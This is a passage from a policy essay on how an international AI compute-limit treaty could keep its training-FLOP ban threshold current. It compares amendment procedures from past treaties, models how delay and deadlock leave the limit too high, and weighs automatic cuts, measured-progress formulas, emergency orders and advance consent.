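| ABM Treaty limits | Either party | Agreement of both, then ratification | Old limit stays | 46 to signature of the 1997 agreements, which never took effect | No | The United States left in 2002 |
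| New START protocol | Either party | Agreement of both in a commission | Old text stays | 0 after signature | No | Small technical changes |
| Open Skies cameras | Any member | Consensus | Old cameras stay | About 96 | No | First digital system approved in 2014 |

The delays are only roughly comparable, because some come from fixed waiting periods and others from one particular dispute.

### The same discovery under each procedure

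Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount needed for a certain dangerous capability when the parties signed. The treaty's technical staff then test some permitted models and find that developers can reach the same capability with a third as much compute, about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Both MIRI-linked drafts provide for such tests. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explains in its notes that even a ban on research into better training methods may not stop all progress.

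The staff propose lowering the compute limit to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. While governments consider the proposal, the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a delay of m months makes the proposed limit too high by a factor of 3^(m/12).

| Procedure | Delay | Proposed limit is too high by a factor of | Compute the capability needs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
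| Emergency order | None | 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Decision before the emergency order lapses | 30 days | 1.1 | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Silence period of the Chemical Weapons Convention, used alone | 90 days | 1.3 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Undisputed change under the same convention | 12 months | 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Montreal adjustment, at the pace of the HCFC deal | 14 months | 3.6 | 9.3 × 10²² FLOP |
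| Disputed change to the chemical weapons lists | 20 months | About 6 | 5.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| MARPOL amendment | 22 months | 7.5 | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Deadlock | 3 years | 27 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The old limit was already three times too high when the test results came in. After a three-year deadlock, it is 81 times too high, and developers can almost reach the capability with a run that the MIRI-linked drafts don't require anyone to report.

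The parties could allow for a known delay by choosing a lower number at the start. Under a 22-month procedure, they would adopt 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. But if progress turned out to be twofold a year, that limit would be about half the right number, and if progress was tenfold, it would be nine times the right number. Under a 30-day procedure, either rate would leave the limit within about 10 percent of the right number, so the parties would also avoid an argument about forecasts.

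Suppose that one of the two leading AI powers opposes the cut because its companies have planned runs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. In the draft with a US–China council, its refusal blocks the cut. Under the rules for the chemical weapons lists, its objection sends the proposal to a conference, where two-thirds of the states voting can impose the cut. The Montreal rules also let states impose the cut over its objection if enough developing and developed countries agree. Under MARPOL's rules, the opponent can opt out, so the lower limit binds every state except the one where it is most needed. New START's quick route would not be available for such a cut.

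Two of these procedures formally allow a majority to bind the opponent, but the opponent might not obey. This was never tested in the ozone and chemical weapons cases, because governments negotiated until everyone accepted the change.

### Who gains when talks fail

The effect of a consensus rule depends on what happens without consensus. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the Council's members cannot agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted." MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same draft describes the technical body as updating the thresholds itself, subject to a veto by either member. A government determined to keep the old limit could still do so by using its veto.

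Under consensus, a government that opposes lowering the limit does not have to persuade anyone, and its position improves while it waits. If the other side offers something in return for a lower limit, the government can reasonably ask for a larger concession the following year, because it would be giving up more.

Changing the default changes which parties have to seek agreement. The next table shows the result of three years without agreement, starting from a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that a dangerous capability requires exactly that much compute at the start, and that the requirement falls threefold a year, to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

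| What happens without agreement | Ban after three years | Compared with the capability's requirement | Who gains by refusing to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number stays the same | 10²⁴ FLOP | 27 times too high | A government that wants larger runs |
| The number halves every year | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.4 times too high | The same government, but much less |
| The number falls to a third every year | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | Equal | A government that wants to keep the capability out of reach |
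| The ban expires | None | No protection | A government that wants to be free of the treaty |
| Permission to train expires, except for very small runs | 10²² FLOP | 3.7 times too low | A government that wants very little training |

Each default requires unanimity to change the outcome, but the results range from no ban to an almost complete one. Negotiators who argue only about whether to have a veto would overlook the choice of default.

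Consensus can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with the default. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes how UN experts began discussing state behavior in cyberspace in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, after which the next round of talks deadlocked. The column concludes that such a process cannot keep pace with AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a compute treaty, whose parties would be revising one number in an existing text, but it suggests that they should settle the principles before signing.

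### Limits that fall or expire by themselves

A schedule of automatic cuts is the most direct way to keep a compute limit from becoming outdated. The treaty would lower the threshold every year unless all parties agreed to stop, much as the original Montreal Protocol scheduled its later cuts in CFCs. In the scenario, the ban's threshold might have fallen to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP before the tests took place.

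Nobody knows the right rate, and a schedule that tightens the limit too fast would forbid harmless work until every government agreed to stop it. Negotiators can reduce this risk by choosing a rate near the low end of the estimates. If the limit halved every year and the true rate of progress was threefold a year, a three-year deadlock would effectively loosen the limit by a factor of 3.4, instead of 27 under a fixed limit. The parties would have much more time to handle the remaining difference, which they could do through ordinary revisions.

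A schedule of automatic cuts also needs a floor. Halving the limit every year lowers it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in less than seven years, and dividing it by three every year does so in about four. At that level, a forbidden run fits on a few chips, and inspectors are unlikely to find it. The parties could stop the automatic cuts at the lowest level they can verify and require a new agreement to go further. The protection would then end while models are still improving, as supporters of a strict treaty would object, but a lower limit that nobody can check would mostly restrict honest developers.

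Drafters could instead let the limit expire after, say, two years. Governments would then have to renegotiate it regularly, so they couldn't ignore changes in hardware. But if they failed to agree, the limit would lapse, as the limits on American and Russian nuclear forces did when New START expired in 2026. That risk would give the government that cared least about the treaty the most leverage in every renewal.

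The drafters could avoid that by making the permission expire. If the parties did not renew the limit, it would drop to a very low level until they did. Both sides would then have a reason to settle, since both would lose their large training runs. However, a country with little to lose from a halt could demand unrelated concessions for its signature, and a country with a large AI industry might leave rather than concede. A grace period and a milder fallback, such as half the old limit, would make the threat less severe and easier to accept.

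### A lower bar for tightening

Under another rule, loosening the limit would require consensus but tightening it would not. In a five-member council, for example, three votes might be enough to lower the threshold, while raising it would take all five. If each member independently had an 80 percent chance of supporting a cut, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least three supported it and a 33 percent chance that all five did.

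In a two-member council, the equivalent rule would let either country lower the limit alone. The country behind in AI could use this to stop its rival's most advanced work. Any mistaken cut would be permanent unless both agreed to reverse it. After ten cuts, each to a third of the previous limit, a ban that originally applied from 10²⁴ FLOP would apply from 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a single H100 can perform in a day.

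The parties could guard against abuse by capping the size of each cut, allowing only one a year, requiring test results from the technical body, and applying the cut equally to the country that asked for it. Equal application would restrain a lagging country very little, since it has few large runs to give up. Limiting cuts to a factor of three a year would do more, because it would give the rival country time to object, negotiate or give notice that it was leaving.

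Allowing a unilateral cut to the limit is less radical than it seems. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse any individual run above 10²² FLOP. If the two governments accept that power, they have already given up much of the freedom that a unilateral cut would take away. Developers would at least find a published limit more predictable than a series of refusals.

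### Formulas tied to measured progress

A formula would adjust the limit to the progress that actually occurs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worked out an example for a related problem. They wanted a common test for whether AI systems had begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate a company's rate of progress as

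(new score − old score) / time between the two releases.

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They applied the test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the rate was 43.6 points a year. This was 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 points a year from two older Claude models, well below the required five.

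This formula measures how fast capabilities rise, whereas a compute limit depends on how much compute a given capability needs. Each year, a treaty's technical staff would have to find the smallest training run that reached a fixed score. If the compute used in that run fell from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the ban's threshold would fall by the same factor without a vote.

Any such formula relies on past results. A limit based on last year's results is a year out of date, so it is three times too high if the requirement falls threefold a year. Unlike the gap under a fixed limit, this gap does not grow, so the drafters can remove most of it by setting the first limit at a third of the measured requirement.

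Manipulation is harder to deal with. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing their threshold, and that outside auditors might then have to examine models earlier. Under a treaty, a developer that had found a more efficient method could keep it out of monitored runs. The measured rate would be too low, so the limit would stay too high, and the developer could use the method in secret.

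Small choices also affect the result. If Anterola and colleagues had compared Mythos with the model released 61 days before it, the ratio would have been 3.3 instead of 2.7. The scores they used, which Anthropic calculated with its own selection of benchmarks, are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. Benchmarks become too easy and need replacing. If the parties have to choose new ones by consensus, a government may be able to veto them even if it cannot veto the limit itself.

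The best protection is to restrict how much the formula can change the limit each year. For example, the limit could fall each year to between a half and a fifth of its previous level, whatever the measurements showed. If true progress was threefold and developers concealed all of it, the limit would be 1.5 times too loose after a year. If someone exaggerated progress as much as possible, it would be about 1.7 times too strict. These errors would compound if they continued, but the parties would have several years to find and correct them.

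### Emergency orders and fallback votes

Emergency orders suit sudden discoveries better than gradual progress. If a new method cut the compute requirement to one-seventh overnight, a director-general could lower the ban threshold the same day and stop runs that were about to start. A 30-day order does little about ordinary progress, which amounts to a factor of only 1.1 in that time.

A one-year order would cover the time an undisputed change to the chemical weapons lists takes, but governments would worry about giving one official so much power over their industries. Under the US–China draft, they would also find it hard to remove a director-general who misused that power, because the Council can recall the director-general only by consensus. They might accept a longer order if it could only lower the limit, by no more than a set amount, and ended early if an independent panel rejected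 the evidence. Governments would still have to appoint the panel's members, so a deadlock over appointments could disable this safeguard.

Voting cannot break a deadlock between two states, because their votes are either unanimous or tied. If the United States and China were the only members, they would have to give a deciding vote to someone else, such as a panel of experts or a third government. With more members, the prospect of a vote can encourage compromise even if no vote is held.

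An outvoted power could leave the treaty, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. Besides the notice period and the surrender of large chip clusters, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests other ways to make leaving harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centers. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could move important data centers to third countries.

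These measures would make a vote much more credible, but they would also require more trust than the vote itself. A government that refuses to let others set its training threshold is unlikely to let a rival turn off its computers. A fallback vote is therefore most useful when the losing side dislikes the decision but still values the treaty, and least useful when that side thinks its security is at stake.

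### Why some treaties change often and others never

The cases above are a small sample. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) covers 371 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015, each with at least three members. By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed 141 of them (38 percent) through amendments or additional protocols. The 230 they had never changed include a 1977 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, even though the techniques had developed further.

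The researchers used event-history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how features affect the rate at which an event occurs. The event here was a formal change, and the clock restarted after each one. The researchers expected governments to revise a treaty when they learned something new about one another or about the problem.

Participation had the clearest effect. Treaties changed more often when many original signatories had not ratified them. In the study's main estimate, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of signatories that had not ratified was associated with a rate of change about 39 percent higher. In 1990, for example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund for developing countries after China and India had refused to join without one. Timing may explain part of the statistical effect, since a treaty that governments revise soon after signing will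 have few ratifications.

Treaties also changed more often when new states joined. Ten countries founded the whaling convention in 1946, mostly to manage whale stocks for hunting. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry, and they set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. A compute treaty that opened its council to new members could likewise change direction, which is one reason its founders might keep their vetoes.

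An explicit procedure for amendments or additions roughly doubled the rate at which treaties changed. Regular meetings of the parties had no statistically clear effect in the main model. Their effect became clear when Laurens and colleagues removed extreme cases such as MARPOL, the most frequently changed treaty, which has no such meetings of its own. Committees of scientists or other outsiders made no clear difference. This gives drafters reason to doubt that an expert panel will keep a compute limit current, although the study recorded only whether a treaty provided for such input, not its quality.

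Surprisingly, treaties whose members had more divergent political preferences changed more often. Governments that disagree may start with a modest text and add to it later. This does not mean that disagreement would help the parties lower a compute limit they had already set.

The findings apply only partly to compute. The study left out treaties between two states, where failed ratifications and new members are rare. It also did not distinguish changes that tightened a treaty from changes that loosened it, and it counted only formal changes. The parties to a 1996 convention on sea turtles, for example, have never amended it but have passed many resolutions under it. A compute treaty would probably depend on quick decisions like these resolutions.

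### How far states can consent in advance

Every remedy that works without a new agreement depends on consent that governments gave when they joined. Bélanger and Morin distinguish this consent from control. A state has control if it can stop a change for everyone, and it keeps its right to consent if no change can bind it against its will. Most treaties that take away control let a state opt out of changes, which preserves its right to consent. Letting states opt out of changes to a compute limit would defeat much of the limit's purpose.

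Only 16 of the 491 amendment procedures in the study could bind a state that had neither accepted a change nor left the treaty. One of these, in the plant protection convention, applies only to amendments that create no new obligations. Parties to the few treaties that allow important changes this way, including the one that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, had never used the power. States therefore have almost no experience of obeying a major amendment they opposed.

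Lawyers disagree about whether treaties should work this way. Some cited by Bélanger and Morin fear that governments, especially those with few diplomats, will end up with duties they never accepted. Others welcome a way around a single state's veto. Defenders of binding majority decisions can argue that each state has consented, since it agreed to the procedure when it ratified the treaty and may leave if it dislikes the results.

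The right to leave is a weak argument for these compute treaties because both MIRI-linked drafts make leaving so difficult and dangerous. A government's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence that it accepts a new limit. The harder it is to leave, the more precisely the original text should define what other governments may later decide.

Consenting in advance to vaguely defined changes also causes disputes within and between countries, as in the American court case on methyl bromide and the negotiations over the shipping carbon price. The objections in both cases are weaker if the treaty states which numbers can change, in which direction and by how much.

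The website draft's notes suggest choosing the procedure for each item by its importance and how quickly technology affects it. These criteria conflict for a training threshold. It is the most important number in the treaty, which calls for a slow, careful procedure, but it is also one of the quickest to become outdated.

A range that governments approve in advance would partly resolve the conflict. The parties might agree that the ban could move only between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP and fall by no more than a factor of three in a year. Before ratifying the treaty, each legislature would know how low the ban could go and that it would take at least four years to get there. Congress could write the same range into American law, so that each cut would not need a new statute. Courts might still ask whether Congress had left too much to an international body, but fixed bounds would weaken that challenge.

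If progress is faster than the drafters expected, a limit confined to a range would become too loose even if nobody used a veto. Governments could approve a wider range, but they would then be consenting to much deeper cuts without knowing whether the evidence would justify them.
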